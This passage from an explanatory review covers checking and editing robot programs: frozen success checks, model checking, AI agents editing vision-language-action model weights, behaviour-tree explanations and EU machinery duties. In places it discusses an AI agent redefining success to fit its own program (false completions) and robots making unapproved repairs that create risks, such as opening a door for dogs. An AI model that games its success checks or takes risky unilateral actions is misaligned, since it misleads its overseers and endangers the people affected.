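| Language model alone | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Ease of use did not differ significantly. The version without confirmation still ran the model checker, but people rated it clearly worse than the full system. Five gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't correct them. This is good evidence that people want to see the rules behind a check. However, Lee and colleagues measured people's opinions of the plans, not how many plans were correct, and no robot carried out the plans.

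### A success check written before the program

A robot program usually contains its own test for whether the task is finished, which can be wrong too. In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a program as a series of stages, each with conditions for moving to the next. Before the agent starts writing, the system creates a separate success check from the user's instruction and freezes it. For "open the drawer", the check requires the drawer to have moved a set distance. If the program reports that it has finished but the check is not met, Wang and colleagues call the run a false completion.

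A controller then runs the program several times in simulation. The system accepts the program if at least one run succeeds and none ends in a false completion. Otherwise, the agent revises the program using a description of what failed. In five attempts at each of nine tasks, 29 of the 45 programs passed at first and another 14 passed after revision, for a total of 43. The most common mistakes involved directions, such as moving an object the wrong way along an axis.

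The rule is strict about false completions but requires only one success, so an unreliable program can pass. A program that succeeds in only 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in a batch of ten. With the controller used for the check, success rates ranged from 58% to 100% across tasks. A small batch can also miss rare false completions.

Wang and colleagues used the accepted programs to train faster controllers, which succeeded in 82% of simulated runs on average. They then trained camera-based policies on recordings from these controllers and ran them on real robots, where they succeeded in 34% of 106 trials across six tasks. The drop is partly due to the change from exact object positions to camera images, so it doesn't mean that the original programs were wrong. But it does show that a program's success in simulation is weak evidence that a policy derived from it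 will work on a real robot.

Separating the success check from the program prevents the agent from redefining success to fit what it wrote. But a check of the outcome alone would still accept the coffee detour in van Waveren and colleagues' kitchen. It would also pass a robot that knocks a glass off the counter while opening a drawer.

### What a pass means

A proof covers every run of the model. For the handover program, this includes runs in which the person takes the cup at once, after a minute or never. The proof doesn't cover a gripper that sticks, because the model contains no such event. A test on a real robot includes the real gripper, but covers only the cases someone has tried. As with the food-cutting robot, a few clean runs can't rule out a rare fault. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 independent runs to get the chance of missing it below 5%, and they must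 all resemble the situations the robot will meet later.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank four approaches from most to least exhaustive: generating a program from a specification, proving that an existing program meets the specification, monitoring the robot as it works, and testing. They recommend combining several, because the less exhaustive methods can handle more complex and realistic systems. For the handover, a proof could cover the order of the states, simulation could cover the arm's movement, and a run-time shield could stop the robot if the person let go too early.

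None of these methods finds a rule that nobody wrote, but they can make it easier for a person to notice that one is missing. Five VeriPlan users said that seeing their requests as a list of rules helped them organise their thoughts and check for omissions. Such a list would probably help someone who had forgotten to type a rule they already had in mind. It would help less with the cup that the robot pulls away, because a person has to imagine that situation before they can notice that it needs a rule.

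### Rechecking after an edit

A proof applies only to the version of the program that was checked. In the handover program, the user edited Offer, but the robot dropped the cup in Release, which the user had not changed. Release had been safe because the robot entered it only when the person was holding the cup. The new time limit let the robot enter Release even when the person was not holding the cup.

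Checking only the changed part is enough if the rest of the program still starts from situations that the earlier check covered. Suppose the user instead changes the route in Approach. If the robot still brings the cup to the person, and nobody has taken hold of it yet, the results for the later states remain valid. The checker still has to confirm that the new route avoids collisions and that the robot always arrives. If the robot didn't arrive, the rule that it eventually retreats could fail.

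Software engineers have automated this for ordinary programs by storing a separate result for each part. In a small example from *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (2013), changing one statement makes an error reachable. The checker finds the error by recalculating the results from the changed statement up to the top of the program and reusing the rest, so it processes seven items instead of 26. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) applies a similar method to a sorting program with a corrected condition. The checker reuses the stored results outside the changed branch and the path above it, but must still follow the program's execution again from the point where the new condition takes effect.

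Behaviour trees seem well suited to this method because they are already divided into branches. But the check has to include the nodes above the edit. In the factory example, moving "stop" below "carry part" changed only the order under the fallback node, so checking the two branches separately would have found nothing. An edited branch can also affect neighbouring branches by changing the physical state, for example by leaving the gripper open when the next branch requires it to be closed.

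Rerunning the whole program is usually the better way to check simulated movement after an edit, because changing one movement may change every later one. If the robot puts the first apple somewhere else, for example, the arm starts its next movement from a different position. A language model may also rewrite more of the program than the user asked for. In RoboCritics, users can choose whether to rerun the program after pressing the fix button. A fix that removes a collision could introduce a new fault, which the critics would not detect until the next run. Wang and colleagues' system avoids this by simulating every repaired program again before accepting it.

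A new gripper, a different table or an additional rule also means checking the program again, even if the program stays the same. Some changes require a new legal assessment too, which a later section covers. People's behaviour can also change. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people become less cautious with machines as they get used to them. Someone who held the cup until the gripper opened in the first week may be reaching for their phone when it opens in the tenth, and the original handover program would then drop the coffee.

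## Editing neural robot policies

A user who moves a branch or adds a time limit is editing a named part of the program. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands and have no such parts. Researchers have recently begun to make targeted edits to these networks, mostly by having an AI agent change some of their numbers.

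### How a VLA turns an instruction into movement

The main experiments all used π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It consists of two networks, described in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026). A vision-language model processes the camera images, the instruction and the position of the arm. A second network, the action expert, uses the results to plan a short series of movements, 15 steps in Abbas and Seraj's version. The robot moves, takes new pictures and plans again. The two networks together contain about 3.35 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

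No part of π0.5 corresponds to "the cube first, then the banana". The network recomputes the order from each new set of pictures, using the same weights for every task. Unlike a test in a decision tree, a signal in a VLA can match a fact about the scene but hardly affect what the robot does. When Abbas and Seraj's robot had to stack a yellow block on a red one, it often reached for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. Signals in the vision-language half clearly differed between the yellow block and the Rubik's cube, but the action expert barely used the difference.

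Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, acknowledge that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of what engineers have for classical robot software. They still steered two VLAs, one of them on a real arm, by changing internal signals during a run. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) mentions speed and height among the behaviours such changes can affect. These changes give an engineer some control over how the robot moves, but they don't produce a list of the conditions under which the robot acts.

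### A hammer that misses the block

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators published a blog post on weight-space programming. In this method, a large language model reads another network's weights and changes them without training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that the examples were fairly simple and the edited models were thousands of times smaller than the model editing them. Within weeks of the post, several groups had tried the idea on robots.

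In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) ran π0.5 in a simulator with two robot arms and identified recurring failures. In one task, the robot had to hit a block with a hammer. In 43% of runs, the hammer swivelled slightly in the gripper, the strike landed 2 to 4.5 cm off the block, and the robot froze.

The editor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with tools to run the policy, record its internal activity and change its weights. It worked in four steps:

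1. It identified the failure from the simulator's exact measurements.
2. It recorded the activity of the action expert's neurons, the small units that combine weighted inputs and pass on the result, and looked for a pattern that marks the stuck state.
3. It chose two neurons that were almost never active, one for each arm. Only six of the 73,728 neurons it surveyed met this description.
4. It rewrote their connections so that they respond to the pattern and nudge the hammer towards the block.

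This changed about 6,000 weights. The edit resembles a new branch in a behaviour tree, "if the strike missed, move towards the block", but its condition is an unnamed pattern of activity in the network. Unlike a branch, the edit can also affect the robot when its condition doesn't hold. A similar edit for putting objects in a basket changed the arm's commands near an object only 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as in other phases of the task.

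The agent's first three hammer edits failed because they either barely changed the robot's actions or caused new misses. The fourth raised success from 56.5% to 70.5% on 200 new scenes. Coelho and Solowjow ran both versions of the policy on the same scenes, so they could count how many scenes each edit turned from failure to success and how many from success to failure.

| Task | Recurring failure | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
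|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit block with hammer | Misses, then freezes | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press bell | Hovers above the bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in basket | Closes gripper beside the object | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
| Move can to pot | Grips the can too high | 200 | 38% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Turn switch | Presses below the switch | None | – | – | – | – |

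The can edit lowered the gripper as intended, but not far enough, and its gain was not statistically significant. The switch edits had too little effect in practice to reach the final test. The hammer edit helped overall, but the edited policy failed in 13 of the 113 scenes (out of 200) that the original policy had solved.

As a control, Coelho and Solowjow reversed the edits. The reversed bell edit lifted the gripper instead of lowering it, and success fell from 91 to 64 out of 100 scenes. The reversed basket edit cut success from 70 to 34 out of 100. Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference, which is good evidence that the real edits worked through the intended correction. An edit with the wrong sign can therefore do a lot of harm, and a person would have little chance of spotting the error among 6,000 changed numbers but could easily see "lift" in place of "lower" in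 a behaviour tree.

Coelho and Solowjow report no tests of the edited policies on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because the agent found the two neurons nearly inactive only on the tasks it checked. If another task activates them, they will push the arm during that task too.

### Copying the effect of a clearer instruction

Abbas and Seraj instead studied a failure to understand an instruction. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", their simulated robot usually picked up the cube and let go of it before reaching the bowl. They replayed 21 of these early releases with the same images but different instructions. Renaming the cube made no difference, but moving "in the bowl" next to "cube" prevented 18 to 20 of the 21 releases. They concluded that the policy had attached "in the bowl" only to the banana.

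The edit copies the effect of the clearer wording, "put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", into the weights. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1 and 2 under the original wording, and the clearer wording would raise its output by 10. The smallest weight change that produces the same increase adds 2 to the first weight and 4 to the second (1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10). The same change adds nothing to the output when the inputs are 2 and −1, but adds 6 when they are 1 and 1. Any situation that produces similar inputs inside the network therefore receives part of the change, whether or not it needs it.

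The full calculation does this for many inputs and outputs at once:

Δ*W* = *K*ᵀ(*KK*ᵀ + *λI*)⁻¹*V*

Here *K* holds the inputs recorded under the original wording, *V* holds the desired changes in output, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small number that limits the size of the weight changes. A Claude Opus agent built the edit from six recorded failures and applied it to 17 layers of the vision-language half.

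On 128 new starting positions, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 cases and breaking two. This is a gain of 62 percentage points (95% interval 52 to 70). However, giving the unedited policy the clearer instruction worked at least as well, succeeding in 57 of 64 starts compared with 50 for the edited policy on the same starts. A person can also read a new instruction and withdraw it, so the edit makes sense mainly where nobody can change the instruction.

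The repair was also large, changing 13.4% of the policy's stored values. Abbas and Seraj tried the same repair in other parts of the network and found that changing fewer values didn't necessarily do less damage. One version altered only 8,056 values, in the last layer before the robot's commands. It made the gripper close at the start of 94% of runs, and the robot never completed the task.

### Fifteen other tasks

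Abbas and Seraj tested the main edit on 15 other tasks to check for damage, and found two large improvements. Picking up a pair of glasses rose from 22 to 44 successes in 64 attempts, and putting a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36. Putting the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at zero. They had not predicted these effects, and an edit that can unexpectedly improve an unrelated task might also make one worse.

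They found no significant change on the other 13 tasks, but the tests could have missed harm. The unedited policy had failed every attempt at four of these tasks, so its results could not have got worse. Most of the others had 32 paired attempts each, and Abbas and Seraj calculate that a test of this size reliably detects only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. The tests also recorded only whether the robot finished, not whether it moved safely.

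### Seven editors working blind

In a separate experiment, seven AI agents, all separate sessions of Claude Opus, each tried to repair a different task. None could see the others' work, the paper or the web. Each agent had 96 practice runs and could build at most two edits, without any training. It then submitted either an edit or the unedited policy. Every submitted edit ran on 64 starts that no agent had seen.

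| Task | Submission | Successes before | Successes after | Fixed | Broken | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, then banana, in bowl | Edit | 11 | 27 | 22 | 6 | 0.004 |
| Pick up glasses | Edit | 18 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Mustard into left bin | Edit | 8 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Cube left of bowl | Unedited policy | – | – | – | – | – |
| Stack three cubes | Unedited policy | – | – | – | – | – |
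| Stack yellow block on red | Unedited policy | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pick up flat box | Unedited policy | – | – | – | – | – |

The *p*-values come from a test that considers only the starts where the outcome changed. For the cube and banana, 28 outcomes changed, 22 of them for the better. Because a chance result is more likely across seven tasks than in one, Abbas and Seraj adjusted the *p*-value from 0.004 to 0.026, which is still significant. The estimated gain is 25 points (95% interval 9 to 41). For the glasses, it is 14 points (about −2 to 30), so the edit may have helped a good deal or not at all.

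The intervals are wide partly because the simulator is not deterministic. About a third of outcomes flipped between runs with the same weights and starting settings. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded on 14 of 16 starts, then on 8 of 16 in a repeat run. A team that tested an edit once on each of 16 starts could easily mistake such a swing for a repair. The same variation may explain some of the 13 scenes that went from success to failure after the hammer edit, although Coelho and Solowjow used a different simulator.

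The four editors that submitted the unedited policy had found no edit worth keeping. On the yellow block, no rewording changed where the arm went, so there was no better behaviour to copy. The editor for the flat box got the robot to lift it in six practice runs, but the box slipped every time. The stacking editor later received more time and built an edit that cut the number of times the gripper closed on empty air from 73 to five. Successes on new starts rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, because the robot still couldn't place the third cube. Abbas and Seraj therefore recommend editing when the policy can already do the task under some input, and training when it can't.

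They later tried the successful blind edit on three other tasks. Performance stayed almost perfect on an easy one, putting a cube in a bowl, and did not improve on the two harder ones. They report no such test for the glasses and mustard edits.

### Edits that can only affect certain words

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, limited the damage by choosing where to edit. A VLA stores each word, or piece of a word, as a row of numbers. Their version of π0.5 could turn on a stove when told to, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". The editor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, moved the rows of unfamiliar words towards those of words the robot handled well:

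new row = (1 − *α*) × old row + *α* × target row

The new row lies halfway between the old row and the target when *α* is 0.5, and equals the target when *α* is 1. The best of three edits changed 65 rows and raised success on 765 new phrasings from 86.3% to 92.0%, fixing 48 phrasings and breaking four.

If an instruction contains none of the 65 edited pieces, the network receives the same numbers as before and calculates the same movement from the same images. This follows from how the network works, so it also holds for tasks nobody tested. In the trials, none of the 430 outcomes for instructions without edited words changed, and neither did any in 360 further runs with other kinds of disturbance. A person can also read this edit, because it amounts to a list of words and their new neighbours.

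The protection does not apply when an edited word appears. If an edit has moved "basin" towards "bowl", the robot may look for a bowl in a kitchen where people call the sink a basin. In 13 further sessions on failures such as changed camera angles and dropped objects, the editor withdrew its proposed edit 12 times, and the one it kept brought no significant gain.

For much smaller networks, software can prove that an edited policy still meets a stated safety rule. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes a policy's weights and a model checker calculates the probability that the policy meets the rule. One repair raised the policy's accuracy to 98.4% but broke the safety rule, and the checker's feedback led to a version that met it again. The method needs a model of every situation the policy could face, which nobody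 has for a robot that works from camera images in an ordinary kitchen.

### A decision tree over named concepts

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing actions with a readable decision tree instead of a neural network. A neural network turns the camera image into values between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "bread inside microwave". The tree uses these values to choose a high-level action, such as "close microwave", and separately trained controllers move the arm. A vision-language model labelled pictures from five demonstrations of each task to train the concept network, but the robot doesn't need that model while it works.

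Wen and colleagues tested ConceptTree on a real robot arm with four tasks of 7 to 11 actions each. They scored each policy by the share of the task it completed before its first wrong choice. A policy that first erred on the fourth of nine actions would score 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. The table compares ConceptTree with a vision-language model that chose actions directly and a linear model that added up weighted values of the same concepts. All three also had information from the previous step.

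| Task | Vision-language model | Linear model | ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heat bread | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Pour cola and store milk | 20% | 87% | 95% |
| Make coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% |

ConceptTree did much better than the unreadable policy in all four tasks. Without the previous step, the vision-language model did slightly better on heating bread (40% to 36%). But these figures don't show how much readability lowers performance, because ConceptTree had learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, while the vision-language model worked from a task description. A fairer comparison would be with an unreadable network trained on the same demonstrations, which Wen and colleagues didn't include. They also had the robot carry out the correct action after each wrong choice, so it never had to deal with its own mistakes.

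The trees themselves have some drawbacks. For the three easier tasks, a decision took three or four tests on average. The coffee tree had about 55 tests in total and still got only 37% of the way through the task. That score rose to 80% with up to ten levels instead of seven and a training setting that put more weight on choosing the right action. But deeper trees are harder to read, and Wen and colleagues warn that the heavier weighting can distort the concept values. Someone also has to review a list of 11 to 21 concepts for every new task.

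The readable part helps engineers find the cause of a robot's mistake. In one run, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, and the tree required more than 0.578. The software finds such faults by comparing the path the tree took with the nearest path that leads to the right action, and it reports the test where the two paths diverge. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1, the tree chose "close microwave". In a VLA, an engineer would have to search through billions of weights for the same fault.

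This corrects only one decision. The weights and the tree stay the same, so the next similar picture may produce 0.555 again. A lasting repair would require retraining the concept network or lowering the threshold, say to 0.55. Lowering the threshold would also change the test's result for every other picture with a value between 0.55 and 0.578, including any in which the bread is still on the counter. Wen and colleagues show one corrected mistake for each task, but they didn't test a lasting change or whether it would harm other decisions. None of their four concept lists includes a person or a hand, so the tree has no test that could stop the robot from closing the microwave door on someone's fingers.

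## Explaining a robot's decisions to the people who run it

The ConceptTree software showed an engineer which test had sent the microwave robot the wrong way. An operator usually starts from what the robot did, and wants to know why it did that, why it didn't do something else, and what has to change. The operator can answer the first question fairly well using a behaviour tree's execution trace, which records which nodes were ticked and what each returned. Answering the other two requires a model of cause and effect.

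### What the trace answers directly

In *Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2020) worked with a mobile robot that collects screws and gears for a gearbox kit. Their software answers questions by looking up names and results in the robot's behavior tree.

| Operator's question | Source of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Name of the running node | Lift torso |
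| Why are you doing this? | Nearest node above it with a different name | Detect screw |
| What is your subgoal? | Name of the subtree | Go pick screw |
| How do you achieve it? | Names of the steps below the subgoal | Move to the screw station, detect screw, pick screw |
| What went wrong? | Failed children of a fallback or retry node | The check for a successful grasp failed |

These answers depend on accurate names. If a user replaces the actions under "pick screw" but keeps the name, the robot will still give "pick screw" as its reason. The answers also give the purpose of an action but not the sensor reading that led to it.

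The trace partly explains why the robot didn't do something else. In the earlier factory example, a user moved "stop" below "carry part", and the robot kept carrying while a person stood close by. The trace shows that "carry part" returned "running" and that "stop" got no tick. It doesn't show whether the robot would have stopped if the person had been closer, because that never happened.

### From a tree to a causal model

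A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) gives the example of a robot that ended a memory exercise because the user's frustration level was 0.8. The robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The paper's software takes a query of the form why(*A*, *B*), where *A* is what happened and *B* is the alternative the operator has in mind.

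The software first builds a causal model, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Each node of the behaviour tree gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. An action node also gets a variable for its decision, because it may choose among several actions. Many of the arrows come from the rules for sequences and fallbacks. In the factory tree, for example, one arrow leads from the result of "carry part" to whether "stop" runs, and others lead from the branches' results to the result of the fallback above them.

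The tree's structure doesn't show which facts each condition or action reads and changes, so somebody has to specify these, along with how the facts affect each other. For example, a distracted user takes longer to answer. An action can change a fact partway through a tick, as when the gripper goes from empty to full, so the model keeps separate copies of a fact for different stages of the tick.

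While the robot works, the software records each node's result and every change in the facts. To answer a query, it restores the recorded situation and searches for a change that would have produced *B*:

1. It keeps only the variables that could have affected the event in the query.
2. It forces one of them to a different value, ignoring whatever would normally determine that value, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The notation for this is Do(*X* = *x*).
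3. If the result is *B*, it reports the variable's real value as a reason for *A*.
4. If no single change works, it tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

### Asking why the robot didn't stop

The search would work as follows for the factory robot with the misplaced branch. The robot is holding a part and keeps moving while a person is 0.8 m away. The operator asks why "stop" didn't run. In the table, the stop branch's distance rule is a single condition, "person too close?"

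| Change tried | Recalculated result | Is it a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 0.2 m | "Carry part" still runs and "stop" gets no tick | No |
| Person at 3.0 m | "Carry part" still runs and "stop" gets no tick | No |
| Robot not holding a part | The carry branch fails, the person is too close, and "stop" runs | Yes |
| "Carry part" returns failure | The carry branch fails, the person is too close, and "stop" runs | Yes |

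In plain English, the robot kept going because it was holding a part, and it would have stopped if its gripper had been empty. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't mention distance, because the robot would have kept carrying the part however close the person came. An operator has to notice that omission to find the fault.

The operator can then ask why the robot was holding a part. A fact has the same value at the start of a tick as at the end of the previous one, so the software can continue the search in the previous tick, where it would find that "fetch part" had succeeded. Repeating this takes the explanation further back in time.

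The search changes facts, decisions and results, but never the order of the branches. It can therefore show the operator a situation in which the robot would have behaved differently, but not how to correct the tree, which is what this operator needs. An operator who learns that the robot kept moving because it was holding a part might tell it to put parts down more often. Moving "stop" back to the top, or restoring the distance check in the carry branch, would fix the fault, but the software tries neither.

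The software's queries and answers are formal statements, which the paper puts into English for illustration. Love and colleagues suggest using a template or a language model to translate them. They also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than a template's.

### Finding a cause that the researchers had planted

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives determined the robot's decision. To test this, Love and colleagues ran a tree, changed one starting fact and ran it again. They had the software explain the first difference in behaviour and checked whether the changed fact was among the reasons it gave.

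They made 1,800 such comparisons with randomly generated trees. The change altered the robot's behaviour in 687 cases, and the software found the cause of every one in less than 0.4 seconds each. In a larger simulation, a robot led a memory exercise using a tree with 33 nodes and 26 facts about the task and the user. The software again found the cause in all 196 cases where behaviour changed, taking about half a second on average.

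These perfect scores on the random tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed. If the causal model is correct, undoing the planted change has to restore the original behaviour, and the search tries every single change. The tests don't measure how often the software would mislead an operator if the model were wrong. For example, if the model omits the fact that fetching fills the gripper, the software can't trace a full gripper back to "fetch part".

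The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which isn't true of a gripper that sometimes slips. It supports sequences and fallbacks but not parallel or decorator nodes. In the memory exercise, it returned an average of about ten explanations per query, and as many as 37. An operator standing next to a stopped robot won't read 37 explanations, so the software would have to pick out the relevant ones.

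Love and colleagues gave the same information to two language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models found the planted cause in 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and the instructions. This comparison favours the search, because one set of instructions allowed the models only a single reason. On a fairer measure, whether a reason was valid at all, the best result was 59%. In 188 of its 190 single-reason answers, phi4 referred to a variable that didn't exist. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of what a language model could do now.

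Even an accurate account of the tree may not reveal the physical cause of a failure. The trace can show that a grasp failed without showing whether the object slipped or the camera's estimate of its position was wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested systems that try to diagnose such failures from the robot's observations. Some almost never gave a diagnosis and others named a cause nearly every time, but none did better than always guessing the most common cause.

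### What people want when a robot changes the plan

People may judge an explanation by whether it makes the robot's behaviour seem sensible, which doesn't mean the explanation is faithful. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied robots that choose a substitute action by themselves when they run into a conflict. They call this a repair, although the robot only changes what it does on that occasion and doesn't edit its task model.

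In the online study, 162 people each read one of six stories. In one, a person asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it not to because they are painting the counter. The robot puts the groceries on the table. Everyone saw four versions of their story in random order.

| Robot's action | Explanation | Found the action appropriate | Found the explanation helpful |
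|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | None | 25% | 14% |
| Repair | Type of conflict | 48% | 58% |
| Repair | Reason for the conflict | 68% | 83% |
| Repair | Reasons for the conflict and the repair | 77% | 93% |

Ratings of trust and satisfaction were significantly higher in all three repair versions than when the robot did nothing. But every repair came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much of this gain came from the explanation. Among the three repair versions, people were more willing to accept a repair when they knew the reasons for it.

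Explaining a robot's decisions can be useful, because an operator who mistakes a sensible detour for a malfunction may interrupt it. But explanations may also lead people to overestimate what the robot can do. After reading one, a participant said, "The robot seems capable of knowing what is best to do." The explanations were scripted, so they were not evidence of what a robot could work out for itself.

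People were less accepting when a repair created a new risk. In one story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door so they could play outside, and 65% of responses called this inappropriate. In another, the robot used its knowledge of the person's routine to decide what to clean, and 37% objected. In a third, it filled one vase with flowers from another, and 52% objected, mainly because this made extra work. In the other three stories, between 11% and 23% objected.

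Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people, eight for each type of risk, after they had talked to a physical robot about similar situations. Seven of the eight in the safety group considered the risk severe. Five wanted the robot to avoid automatic repairs in such cases, and participants generally wanted it to stop and tell them before continuing. Some wanted fixed rules, such as never letting children outside without an adult. They also wanted detailed explanations so they could help decide what to do next.

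Only four of the eight people in the privacy group considered that risk severe. Most cared more about the robot being useful, as long as they knew what it was doing and stayed in control. Four would let it make repairs by itself within limits they had chosen, such as which rooms it could enter and what information it could use. Five wanted an explanation when a repair involved a privacy risk or when they asked for one. They expected the explanation to cover the source of the conflict, the risks and how the robot had responded.

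These preferences come from a small number of interviews, but they affect when a robot should explain itself. An explanation after the repair may be enough when the robot has used someone's routine within agreed limits, but it comes too late when a back door is open.

Trust can also recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and then chose between betting on the robot and entering a coin lottery, with $2 of their payment at stake. When a success immediately followed a failure, people were as confident in the robot as they were after a success with no failure before it. Mistakes in the plan, such as moving the wrong object, reduced confidence the least. But a fault in the plan can return whenever the same situation does, so a single success is weak evidence that somebody has fixed it.

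### Learning to predict a robot from wrong examples

An operator who understands a policy should be able to predict what the robot will do in a new situation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether people learn this better by correcting wrong examples, as some pupils do in mathematics lessons.

Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered a package on a small grid, where every move carried a penalty, mud added a further penalty and recharge stations earned a reward. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its moves. Coloured shapes represented things like mud, so people had to work out the penalties from demonstrations.

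Between demonstrations, everyone practised on new grids. One group predicted the robot's route, and another also explained their reasoning. The third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and then gave the right route. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud as if it counted as less than two ordinary moves.

Everyone then predicted routes on further grids, and 30 people took another test a day or so later. Narayan counted correct routes and measured regret, the difference in total reward between the best route and the person's route. Suppose each move reduces the reward by 1 and crossing mud reduces it by an extra 3. Crossing the mud to save two moves then has a regret of 1. Regret distinguishes a near miss from a route that shows no understanding of the penalties.

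The type of practice had no significant effect on the number of correct routes in the immediate test (*p* = 0.53) or the later one (*p* = 0.87), and the regret scores didn't differ significantly either. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, but the differences in improvement weren't significant (*p* = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret). The thesis's abstract nevertheless presents this pattern as better retention.

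The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Narayan estimates that doing so would take at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, but the later test had 8 to 12 per group. Five of the 13 people who had only explained their own predictions didn't return, which makes that group's improvement especially uncertain.

People whose explanations mentioned costs and rewards generally predicted better than those who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. This may mean thinking about costs helps, or that people who are good at such puzzles tend to think that way.

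Participants also rated how much each exercise had improved their understanding, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between groups either. In the pilot, people often gave higher ratings to tests that confirmed what they already believed. A robot's explanations could therefore get high ratings for matching what operators expect, even if they don't correct the operators' mistakes.

### From an explanation to a safer edit

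Faithfulness, prediction and trust do not always go together. The explanation for the factory robot is faithful, but an operator may still wrongly predict that the robot will stop if someone comes closer. The statement "I am carrying the part safely" might raise trust although it is false. The three main studies each measured a different property.

| Study | Faithfulness | Prediction | Trust | Safety of a later edit |
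|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues | Tested in simulation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Ratings rose with repair and explanation together | Not tested |
| Narayan | Not tested | No significant improvement | Not tested | Not tested |

A good result in one column doesn't imply a good result in the next. For instance, players who could see their cooking partner's tree had a faithful account of its policy but didn't score significantly higher. The decision trees that explain a shield are also faithful, but nobody has tested whether people understand them. A 2021 study by Das and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, comes closer to what an editor needs. It found that explanations that included the context and the robot's earlier actions helped non-experts identify a robot's problem. A good edit requires identifying the problem,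 but the person still has to choose the right change.

Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *How much informative is your XAI?*, propose measuring what people learn separately from how satisfied they are. "XAI" is short for explainable AI. In their planned experiment, people with no knowledge of nuclear power would run a simulated plant with advice from a robot. Each person's score would be

*a* × Σ *γⱼ* × (rules learned about feature *j* ÷ all rules about feature *j*)

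where *a* is the accuracy of the robot's AI and the weights *γⱼ* add up to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and there are two equally weighted features, temperature and pressure. Someone who learns three of the four temperature rules and one of the two pressure rules scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.56.

The weights reflect how hard a feature's rules are to learn, not how dangerous it is to miss one. A person could therefore score well without learning the rule that prevents damage to the plant, even though that rule should count most for someone about to edit a robot.

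A direct test would give operators the factory tree with the misplaced "stop" branch and show the explanation to only half of them. Everyone would then edit the tree, and the researchers would run each edited tree with a person at several distances, with and without a part in the gripper. Asking the operators how well they understood the robot wouldn't be enough, because someone could feel sure of the explanation and still leave "stop" in the wrong place.

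## Safety duties when a user changes a working robot

Suppose a robot arm and a worker share an assembly station. The arm takes a pump housing from a rack, sets it in a clamp and waits while the worker fits the screws. When the worker has moved back and pressed a button, the arm takes the finished housing away. The company that built the station assessed it as safe. Weeks later, the worker moves a point on the arm's path, raises its speed or changes the order of its tasks. Any of these edits can invalidate the assessment. Some would also make the person responsible the station's new manufacturer under European law.

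### What the original assessment covered

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks before it goes into use. For this station, the manufacturer is the company that combined the arm, gripper and clamp. A factory that builds a station for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The assessment has five steps:

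1. Set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that people's behaviour makes predictable.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
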